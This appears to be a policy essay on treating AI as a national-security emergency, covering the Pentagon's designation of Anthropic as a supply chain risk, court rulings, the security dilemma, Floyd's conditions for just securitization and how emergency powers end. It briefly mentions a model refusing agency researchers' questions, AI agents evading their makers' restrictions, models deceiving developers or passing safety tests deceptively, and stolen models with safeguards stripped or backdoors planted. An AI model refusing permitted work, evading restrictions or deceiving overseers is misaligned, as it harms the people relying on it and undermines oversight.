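American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction and could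 not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until five o'clock that Friday to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers whose products might compromise government systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how a company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the Act to let officials "extort American companies," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

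Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Officials had been one of the audiences whose reluctance might stop an emergency measure, but these officials began to comply the same day. A message inside the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. (Cancelling software is admittedly easier than running a new program.)

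The formal designation followed on 3 March. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said the two sides were "very close." The NSA had begun using a newer Anthropic model by April, according to news reports that the court cites.

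Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was not inherently riskier than other AI models, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. Lin also found that the statute Hegseth had cited, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns sabotage by an adversary and doesn't let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

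But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person," rather than an adversary, may manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge would have. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives.

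The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract negotiations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court excused the lack of prior notice because the matter was urgent, noting that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

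At the end of November both rulings stood. Lin's injunction blocked the first designation and the wider ban on contractors, while the second designation still let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

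The Pentagon's worry is reasonable. A commander shouldn't have to wonder whether software will refuse an order, and even a Lawfare article that finds serious legal problems with the designation accepts that Claude raises some reliability concerns. But the Pentagon's reasoning extends too far. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. A law that people associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to any American company that puts conditions on what it sells.

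The dispute suggests that a declaration would add less to the government's power than people on either side of the AI debate tend to assume. The Pentagon used procurement law and its position as a very large customer to put severe pressure on Anthropic. The judges who deferred to Hegseth did so partly because of an actual war, which could be cited without declaring an emergency. Still, Hegseth didn't get what he first asked for. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon began removing a model that he had praised for its "exquisite capabilities." The pressure may have worked better on other companies, but this would be hard to detect, since a company that quietly drops a restriction leaves no court record.

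### Two proposals for government control

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. None of this required a declared emergency. The program would have involved less government control than the original Manhattan Project, which the Army owned. Private companies would have kept their models, and the Pentagon would have become a more powerful customer.

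In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, without an act of Congress. The order compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the program belongs to the Energy Department and its purpose is to use AI for scientific research. The department is civilian but also makes nuclear weapons, so the choice is only partly reassuring to anyone worried about militarization.

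In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that the president should declare a national emergency and appoint government-paid directors to the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. These directors would have no vote but could read every internal document about AI development. They would report to the president and then to Congress. The arrangement would expire after a year unless the directors identified national security concerns, and the secretary of defense would review any renewal.

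This is a clever way to get information without seizing anything, but its legal basis is weak. A declaration would need a statute that lets the president appoint company directors, and the article names none, relying instead on his inherent power to defend the country. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument when Truman seized the steel mills, but the article replies that steel could never have threatened the existence of the state. This reply is a clear case of securitization because it treats the size of the threat as a source of authority that the law does not provide. The article even suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied the chief justice in 1861.

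No president adopted the plan. Biden's AI order of October 2023 pursued part of its aim by milder means, using the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department. This gave a civilian department some of the information that the directors would have gathered. But the arrangement depended on an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025.

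### The security dilemma

A government can make itself less safe by trying to protect itself. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the *security dilemma*. One state arms out of fear, and its neighbor arms in return because it cannot be sure the weapons are only for defense. This can happen even when neither state wants to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier and the two kinds of preparation look the same.

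Advanced AI may be close to that worst case. A model that finds weaknesses in American software for engineers to repair can also find weaknesses in Chinese software. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, warns that AI may give attackers a fundamental advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons. It recommends measures ranging from protecting American laboratories against spies to a "toolkit" for tracking and potentially disabling dangerous foreign projects. An American might regard all of these as precautions, but a Chinese official who read about the toolkit would probably hide his country's laboratories better and want a toolkit of his own.

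In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to the Manhattan Project idea, arguing that an open American push for control through superintelligence would provoke hostile countermeasures, possibly including sabotage. Schmidt had led Google and Wang ran a company with Pentagon contracts, so the argument did not come from the usual opponents of military technology.

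A declaration might worsen the dilemma by announcing that AI is a matter of national survival. But foreign intelligence services pay more attention to chips, budgets and capabilities than to speeches, and the United States has officially treated Chinese AI as an emergency since 2023. The effect would depend more on the declaration's terms than on the word "emergency". A declaration that restricted American laboratories in ways foreigners could verify might reassure Beijing, while one that put the laboratories under the Pentagon would alarm it.

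### Dangers that armies are not built for

Daniel Deudney made the classic argument against giving the wrong problem to security institutions. His 1990 article *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* compares pollution with the interstate violence that armies exist to deal with. Both can kill people, he wrote, but so can disease and accidents, which people don't usually call threats to national security. Like Wæver, he stressed that pollution is mostly unintentional. He also pointed out that pollution crosses borders and often starts inside the country, whereas an attack comes from outside.

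Deudney also thought the two problems needed different institutions. Military organizations tend to be secretive, centralized and hierarchical, and citizens leave the work to specialists, whereas reducing pollution requires almost everyone to change their everyday behavior. He worried that environmentalists who appealed to nationalist feeling would weaken the sense of a common world that their cause needed. Sanders runs the same risk by asking for a "national" emergency to protect the human race.

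AI fits Deudney's argument only in part. Spies who steal a model and criminals who use it to attack a hospital act deliberately, and security agencies know how to deal with them. A small number of companies build the most advanced systems in large data centers, so controlling development doesn't require billions of people to change their habits. The argument fits accidents and loss of control much better. Engineers understand a strange failure faster if they can compare it with failures at other companies, and classification would make that harder. A model that deceives its own developers is also a domestic danger, and an organization trained to look for foreign enemies might notice it late.

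### The case for security agencies

Supporters of a leading role for security agencies point to the threat that AI companies face from foreign states. Mahmood argues that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best model. Thieves could then easily remove the model's safeguards. A foreign intelligence service might instead secretly plant harmful behavior in a model. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are attempting such attacks because they read those groups' communications, and a regulator cannot get the same information from questionnaires.

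Security agencies also have the secure buildings and cleared staff to run tests that nobody should publish. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is partly a set of instructions for building one. The time available may also be short. Mahmood says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release, catch up with the most advanced systems in about three months on average. If a model could attack power grids today, a regulator that spent three months taking public comments would finish at about the time anyone could download a model that could do the same.

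The last part of the case concerns democratic authority. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the American people. A company that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. On this view, civilian control of AI could mean control by unelected executives.

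These are real strengths, but most of them don't require a security agency to give orders to AI companies.

| What security agencies can offer | How a company or regulator could use it | Who needs power to give orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence about hackers and foreign states** | Receive warnings and report attacks | Nobody, if both sides are willing to share |
| **Protection of models from theft** | Have experts test its defenses and screen staff | A civilian regulator, if companies ignore the advice |
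| **Classified tests** | Give cleared testers access to the model | A civilian regulator, if companies refuse access |
| **Rapid warning that a model is dangerous** | Restrict the model or switch it off | A civilian regulator, with a court able to review the order |
| **Operations against attackers abroad** | Supply technical information | Military and intelligence agencies |

Companies already share intelligence largely without being ordered to. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and the current stopgap expires on 11 December. Companies would be much less willing to share information if they feared the government would use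 their reports against them.

The need for speed is the strongest argument for command, but the command can be civilian. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian regulator, ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 soon did. It could do this because it had legal authority, staff on duty at all hours and direct contact with the pilots. No American AI regulator has any of these yet, so for now an NSA official might well be the best person to call a company about a dangerous model. The company would still have to switch the model off, because it runs the servers.

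Operations abroad, such as breaking into a foreign army's computers, require military or intelligence command. The armed forces also need authority over how their own people use AI in war, and they can refuse to buy a model whose conditions they dislike. But authority over soldiers and weapons doesn't imply authority over everything a supplier builds or sells to others. Congress could write that distinction into the procurement laws without waiting for the appeals court to decide whether to rehear Anthropic's case.

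## When a declaration would be justified and how it could end

Someone can oppose giving the Pentagon control over AI companies and still think a president should sometimes declare an emergency over AI. If an AI system were shutting down hospitals across the country, few people would want the president to wait for Congress to hold hearings. But presidents rarely face a case that clear, and scholars of securitization disagree about whether the benefits of emergency politics ever outweigh the harms.

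### Whether emergency politics can be right

Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, and the 1998 book describes security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. But *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) quotes him accepting that an analyst who wants to reduce violence may occasionally have to use "the dubious instrument of securitisation".

Claudia Aradau took a harder line in 2004, objecting that emergency politics is undemocratic. As Roe (2012) summarizes her argument in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, emergency politics builds fast-track decisions into government and turns some people into enemies. She wanted people to struggle against security in the name of emancipation, roughly a politics in which everyone counts as an equal.

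Taureck replied that Aradau had confused the question of what people do when they call something a security matter with the question of whether they should. Wæver's theory is a tool for studying only the first question. This defends the theory well enough, but it doesn't help a president decide whether to sign a declaration. Taureck later took up the moral question herself, under the name Rita Floyd.

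In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on Floyd's work, Roe argues that Aradau treats one kind of security as if it were the only kind. His example is a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can install alarms, or the city can open youth centers that teach job skills. Each may make people safer, but only the arrests treat the young people as enemies. For a dangerous AI model, the equivalents might be destroying it, limiting what it can do, or changing the commercial pressure that led a company to release it too early.

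Roe also points out that a legislature can debate at length and still approve violent measures. Conversely, the order that grounded American aircraft on 11 September 2001 was extremely fast but didn't treat the airlines or their passengers as enemies. So Aradau's two objections don't always apply together. Her worry about enemies is strongest for a declaration aimed at China and much weaker for one about an accident in a California data center. Her worry about speed applies to both, because a president who acts alone over an accident has still bypassed Congress.

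### Floyd's conditions for a just securitization

Floyd adapted her conditions from just war theory, which addresses when people may go to war and how they may fight. Her 2019 book, *The Morality of Security*, gives five conditions for starting a securitization and three for carrying it out. Unlike the Copenhagen School, she requires the threat to be real. Her standard is so high that, as she concedes, perhaps no securitization has ever met it.

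Suppose that in December 2026 a president declared an emergency over the loss of human control of AI and ordered companies to stop training their most advanced models. (Whether any statute would let her do this is a separate problem.)

| Condition | What Floyd requires | The AI declaration | Does the answer depend on disputed facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just reason** | A real and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, a non-human species or an ecosystem | Unclear: AI agents have evaded their makers' restrictions, but nobody has shown that they threaten survival | Yes: how likely a loss of control is, and how soon |
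| **Just referent** | The referent object is human beings, or something that serves basic human needs | Met, if the aim is to protect humanity | No |
| **Right intention** | The actor sincerely intends to protect that referent object | Doubtful if the order spares a favored company | Yes: the president's motives |
| **Proportionality of the decision** | The expected good is greater than the expected harm | Unclear | Yes: how much danger a pause removes, and which benefits it delays |
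| **Chance of success** | Better prospects than less harmful options | Unclear | Yes: whether Congress could act in time, and whether foreign developers would continue |
| **Proportionality of the measures** | The measures suit the threat and aim only at that threat | Met by a narrow order, but not by one that also restricts ordinary software | Partly: experts disagree about which training is dangerous |
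| **Necessity** | The measures work, do as little harm as possible, and harm the referent object less than giving up would | Unclear: limits on how people use the models might be enough | Yes: whether milder limits would work |
| **Discrimination** | Officials respect a limited set of relevant human rights | Met if, for example, they don't silence researchers or read users' private messages | No: it depends on how officials behave |

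The just reason matters most, because Floyd holds that a securitization without a just cause cannot satisfy the other conditions even in principle. A president could have a just reason without proving that AI might kill everyone. For example, a model that was about to poison a city's water would threaten the survival of individual people.

A declaration meant to keep the United States ahead of China would have trouble meeting Floyd's requirement of a just referent. A political order qualifies if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders, but a technological lead is not a political order. The president would have to show that Americans or their form of government would be in mortal danger without the lead.

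When the president weighs good against harm, she may count only the good of removing the threat she named. If she declared an emergency over loss of control of AI, she couldn't count the jobs that a pause might save as a benefit. Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, considers measures impermissible if they exceed the threat or target another issue, so the president also could not use the emergency to win a trade dispute over chips.

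Floyd leaves out a condition that just war theorists usually include, that a legitimate authority must make the decision. Her reasons are that, in the Copenhagen School's theory, many kinds of actor can securitize, and that she thinks the conditions on intention and referent object already exclude self-serving actors. On her view, whether a security agency or a civilian regulator makes the finding matters morally only if they differ in some other way, such as in their sincerity or the harm they would cause. Her approach works best when everybody can see the threat. Five of the eight answers in the table depend on disputed facts and a sixth partly does, so somebody has to settle those facts, and people have good reason to care whether they can check that body's work.

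Ian Loader, a criminologist who took part in the symposium, argues that Floyd's conditions are hard to apply in practice. They require officials to take time to gather evidence and compare several possible futures, but people who securitize an issue claim that there is no time. Those people may also deny that they are securitizing anything, and so refuse to apply the conditions at all. Officials could do much of the work in advance by deciding what evidence would justify which measures. They could not yet judge a particular president's intentions, but they could at least estimate the losses a halt in training would cause.

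### Managing a risk instead of fighting a threat

A government that expects AI to be dangerous for decades may do better to manage the danger than to declare an emergency. *Securitisation and riskification* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threat-based security, which deals with direct causes of harm such as an attacking army, from riskification, which uses lasting precautions to deal with the conditions that make harm possible. If an AI model breaks into a waterworks, the emergency response is to disconnect the model. Riskification would mean requiring every waterworks to keep manual controls and every developer to leave a margin of safety, even if no attack had occurred.

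In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life. He relies on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated technology and thought some were inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is little slack for correcting errors. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson therefore recommends investing in the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. He thinks this would also help a country compete, since one that reached advanced AI second but had fewer disasters might gain more from it.

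That argument could appeal to people like Clayton who care most about winning the race. But it rests on hypothetical futures, and Jackson deliberately sets aside the most extreme ones. Resilience is a good response to disruptions such as a week without online banking, but it doesn't help against a disaster from which nobody recovers.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells argue that governments should manage AI's risks through existing institutions and ordinary policy, and eventually treat AI as a political subject like any other, on which people can bargain and compromise. In their view, many proposed rules don't need securitization. Drug and aircraft companies already have to report on the safety of their products, so requiring AI developers to report their test results would be fairly normal. They think governments would probably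 need securitization to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability. Sanders's regulator would be closer to that kind of control than to a reporting requirement.

They prefer risk management for two main reasons. Talking about threats sustains a feeling of constant crisis, which diverts money from other needs and helps governments justify surveillance. It also makes agreement with rivals harder, whereas rivals can more easily discuss a risk they share. But they admit that risk management has its own drawbacks. People may come to feel permanently unsafe and start policing themselves. Risk management also requires trust between countries and rules that keep up with the technology, both of which are hard to arrange.

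Their recommendation goes further than their evidence. The texts they studied can show how officials and experts talk about AI, but not which approach prevents more harm. Some measures also fit both approaches. By their own account, if the United States made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, this would also keep the models from terrorists and so protect other countries.

### Whether ordinary policy is too slow

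The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT did not exist when the process began. Anyone who thinks humans could lose control of AI within a few years may conclude from this timetable that only emergency powers are fast enough.

Emergency powers can be slow too, as the Treasury's long-delayed rules on investment in Chinese AI show. Congress could give a civilian regulator the kind of authority that aviation officials used in 2001, and let it suspend a dangerous AI model for a few days while a court reviewed the order. This ordinary law would work faster than most emergency powers. But Congress has not passed it, so a president who learned of a danger today would have to either ask the company to act voluntarily or look for an emergency statute that applies.

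In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that securitization becomes a duty only after people have tried plausible, less harmful alternatives and failed. By that standard, no American president has a duty to declare an AI emergency, because Congress has hardly tried to regulate the most advanced models. If the danger could be irreversible, though, trying the alternatives first might use up all the time available to prevent it. Floyd partly avoids this problem by separating duty from permission. A president may securitize before the alternatives have failed if the evidence suggests that securitization is more likely to work.

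Climate policy shows that frightening language does not always produce fast action. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) finds that people often describe climate change as an apocalypse, but that this has rarely led to exceptional measures. Governments have mostly responded with piecemeal, technocratic risk management. That is reassuring for people who mainly worry about emergency powers, though it is discouraging for those more concerned about the climate.

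### An illustration of the two errors

A president who has to decide before the facts are clear could declare an emergency that isn't real or fail to declare one that is. How likely the emergency has to be to justify a declaration depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, M the loss that a timely declaration would avoid, and F the cost of a false declaration. Declaring avoids an expected loss of p × M and risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is therefore the better choice when

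p > F ÷ (F + M)

To use invented numbers, if a false declaration does 1 unit of harm and a timely one prevents 9, the president should declare an emergency once the probability that the threat is real exceeds 10 percent. If she expects the declaring body to respond with measures that triple the harm of a false alarm, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

| Situation | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
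| **Starting case** | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| **The body's measures triple the cost of a false alarm** | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| **The same measures also avoid three times the loss** | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| **Ordinary law would already avoid two-thirds of the loss** | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| **After a false alarm, people cooperate less and the declaration avoids less** | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The third row is the best argument for a security agency, because harsher measures don't raise the threshold if they are proportionally more effective. The fourth row shows why a president should compare a declaration with what ordinary policy would achieve, rather than with doing nothing. The last row roughly quantifies the "boy who cried wolf" argument. The formula treats each decision as if it were the only one, but a false alarm today also makes the next declaration less useful.

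The formula also assumes that a correct declaration does no harm, which is unrealistic. Stopping a dangerous model might also stop a hospital's software, and officials could abuse their powers during a real emergency as easily as during a false one. If the measures do the same harm in either case, the threshold becomes F ÷ M. In the starting case, this raises it only from 10 to 11 percent, but if the body's measures triple the harm, it rises from 25 to 33 percent.

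Nobody knows the real numbers. Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction is at or above the first threshold, but the president would need to know the chance that there is an emergency now and that this declaration would help. M is also hard to set if it includes human extinction. Setting it at 9,999 lowers the threshold to 0.01 percent, and almost any frightening story would then justify a declaration. An opponent could raise F just as freely by arguing that a permanent dictatorship would also be an enormous loss.

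There is little evidence about how much difference the declaring body makes. F. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages in official texts by subject. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the labels in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and 1.60 percent in Biden's AI order of October 2023, while "regulation" made up 3.34 and 20.32 percent, respectively. This difference may not be due to the Commission being a security body, since "militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the labels in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, a civilian body. The subject of that report probably explains its figure better than the institution does.

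### Frazier's reforms and the COVID-19 experience

Kevin Frazier argued in an October 2026 post for the Cato Institute that legislatures should limit emergency powers over AI before anyone is tempted to abuse them. He was writing mainly about state governors. Lawmakers in many states designed emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but these laws cover any "man-made" event threatening life or property, which might well include an AI incident. A governor who declares an emergency under such a law can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property.

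Frazier bases his argument on the pandemic, when governors used emergency powers for months before states limited them. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to limit declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also passed limits. By then people had strong feelings about particular governors and lockdowns, which Frazier thinks made the reforms needlessly partisan.

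Under his proposals, a governor would need objective findings that others can verify to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a laboratory's warning that nobody else had examined. The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it. A ratified declaration would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking property or suspending unrelated statutes.

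The ratification rule would reverse the default in the National Emergencies Act, because an emergency would end if the legislature did nothing. But a deadlocked legislature could let a real emergency lapse, and some legislatures are out of session for much of the time. The Texas legislature, for example, normally meets for 140 days every two years, so the governor would have to call a special session for it to ratify a declaration made at any other time.

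The trigger is harder to design. Frazier's example is an AI system disrupting the power grid, which investigators could confirm after it happened. His rule suits dangers like this, where the first incident would be bad but recoverable. It suits loss of control less well, because a confirmed case might come too late. The trigger could instead be an independent body certifying that a model had failed a particular safety test. That body would need more secure independence than the American government's current civilian testers have.

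### How an emergency ends

Floyd argues that a just cause only permits people to start a securitization, but that they have a duty to end it once the threat is gone. If it was unjust from the beginning, they must end it immediately. She says they should ideally announce the end in public and drop the security language and the measures at once. They should then repair the damage so that the issue doesn't become an emergency again. After an AI emergency, this might mean deleting the data that officials collected or compensating a company they wrongly shut down.

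Expiry dates are the simplest way to end emergency measures, but they often fail. Fiona de Londras, a law professor who contributed to the symposium by Floyd and colleagues, gives counterterrorism as an example. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions required states to collect airline passenger data and build biometric databases. Some of the UN bodies that run this system have mandates with end dates, but these are always renewed. De Londras doubts that the word "emergency" still fits, because the governments that designed these measures never meant them to be temporary.

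Loader adds that powers tend to spread, since governments have often used counterterrorism powers for other purposes. An expiry date works better if officials must prove their case again from the beginning, as Frazier proposes, and if the law forbids them to use the powers for anything else in the meantime.

If officials state an end condition when they declare the emergency, everyone knows in advance what they are waiting for. The condition should be specific enough for a company to work toward and a judge to check, such as "until three independent laboratories have failed to make the model attack a power plant." "Until the threat has passed" is too vague, because officials can always say that it hasn't. Even a specific condition could be the wrong test, so officials would need a way to change it, but they should have to explain the change in public.

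The law can also separate the body that decides whether there is an emergency from the body that acts on it. The Medicare waivers during COVID-19 needed both the health secretary's declaration and the president's, so either official could end them. An AI law could similarly let the president impose restrictions that lapse if a civilian technical body stops certifying the danger. The certifying body should not gain staff or money from a longer emergency.

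Publishing the evidence lets people outside the government argue that an emergency should end. Officials can withhold the details of an attack while disclosing what kind of harm a model could do, how many models failed the test and what score would count as passing. Congress could require an unclassified finding before each renewal and have the emergency lapse without one. Intelligence agencies would object that even a summary helps adversaries. Sometimes they would be right, and a committee could then hear the evidence in private, but the public would have to trust its judgment.

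### An end condition for a technology that keeps advancing

An emergency declared over an epidemic can end when people stop catching the disease, but one declared over "advanced AI" may never end, because developers will probably keep building more capable models. Floyd's rule on timing doesn't solve this. It lets a securitization continue until officials have neutralized the original threat and any related new ones, and each new model could count as a related new threat.

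One solution is to declare an emergency only over a particular incident or capability, so that officials have a specific task to finish. If a model can break into waterworks, the emergency could end when its developer has fixed or withdrawn it and the waterworks have repaired their systems. This works less well if people can download the model, because nobody can recall every copy. The end of the emergency would then have to depend on the waterworks' repairs alone.

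Another possibility is to compare what AI systems can do with how well people can control them. The AI companies' promises to pause, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders wants to hold them to, were based on this comparison. A pause could therefore end when a developer showed that its safeguards worked, however capable its models had become. But a sufficiently deceptive model might pass the test, and developers would have to repeat the test for every new model. Requiring every new model to pass a test before release is a form of licensing, which calls for an ordinary statute rather than an emergency declaration.

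A president could also declare an emergency to gain time until ordinary institutions are ready. Sanders's proposed pause has an end condition of this kind, but his ban on superintelligence has none. A permanent ban, whatever its merits, makes no sense as an emergency measure. If Congress wants a prohibition to last as long as the technology exists, it should pass it as ordinary law, which a later Congress can repeal.

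If an emergency is set to end only when new institutions replace the emergency powers, people who like those powers can delay the institutions. Even after Congress acts, the emergency may continue, as the ones over export controls and investment in Chinese technology did. Congress could prevent this by stating in any future AI law that the emergency ends on the day the law takes effect.
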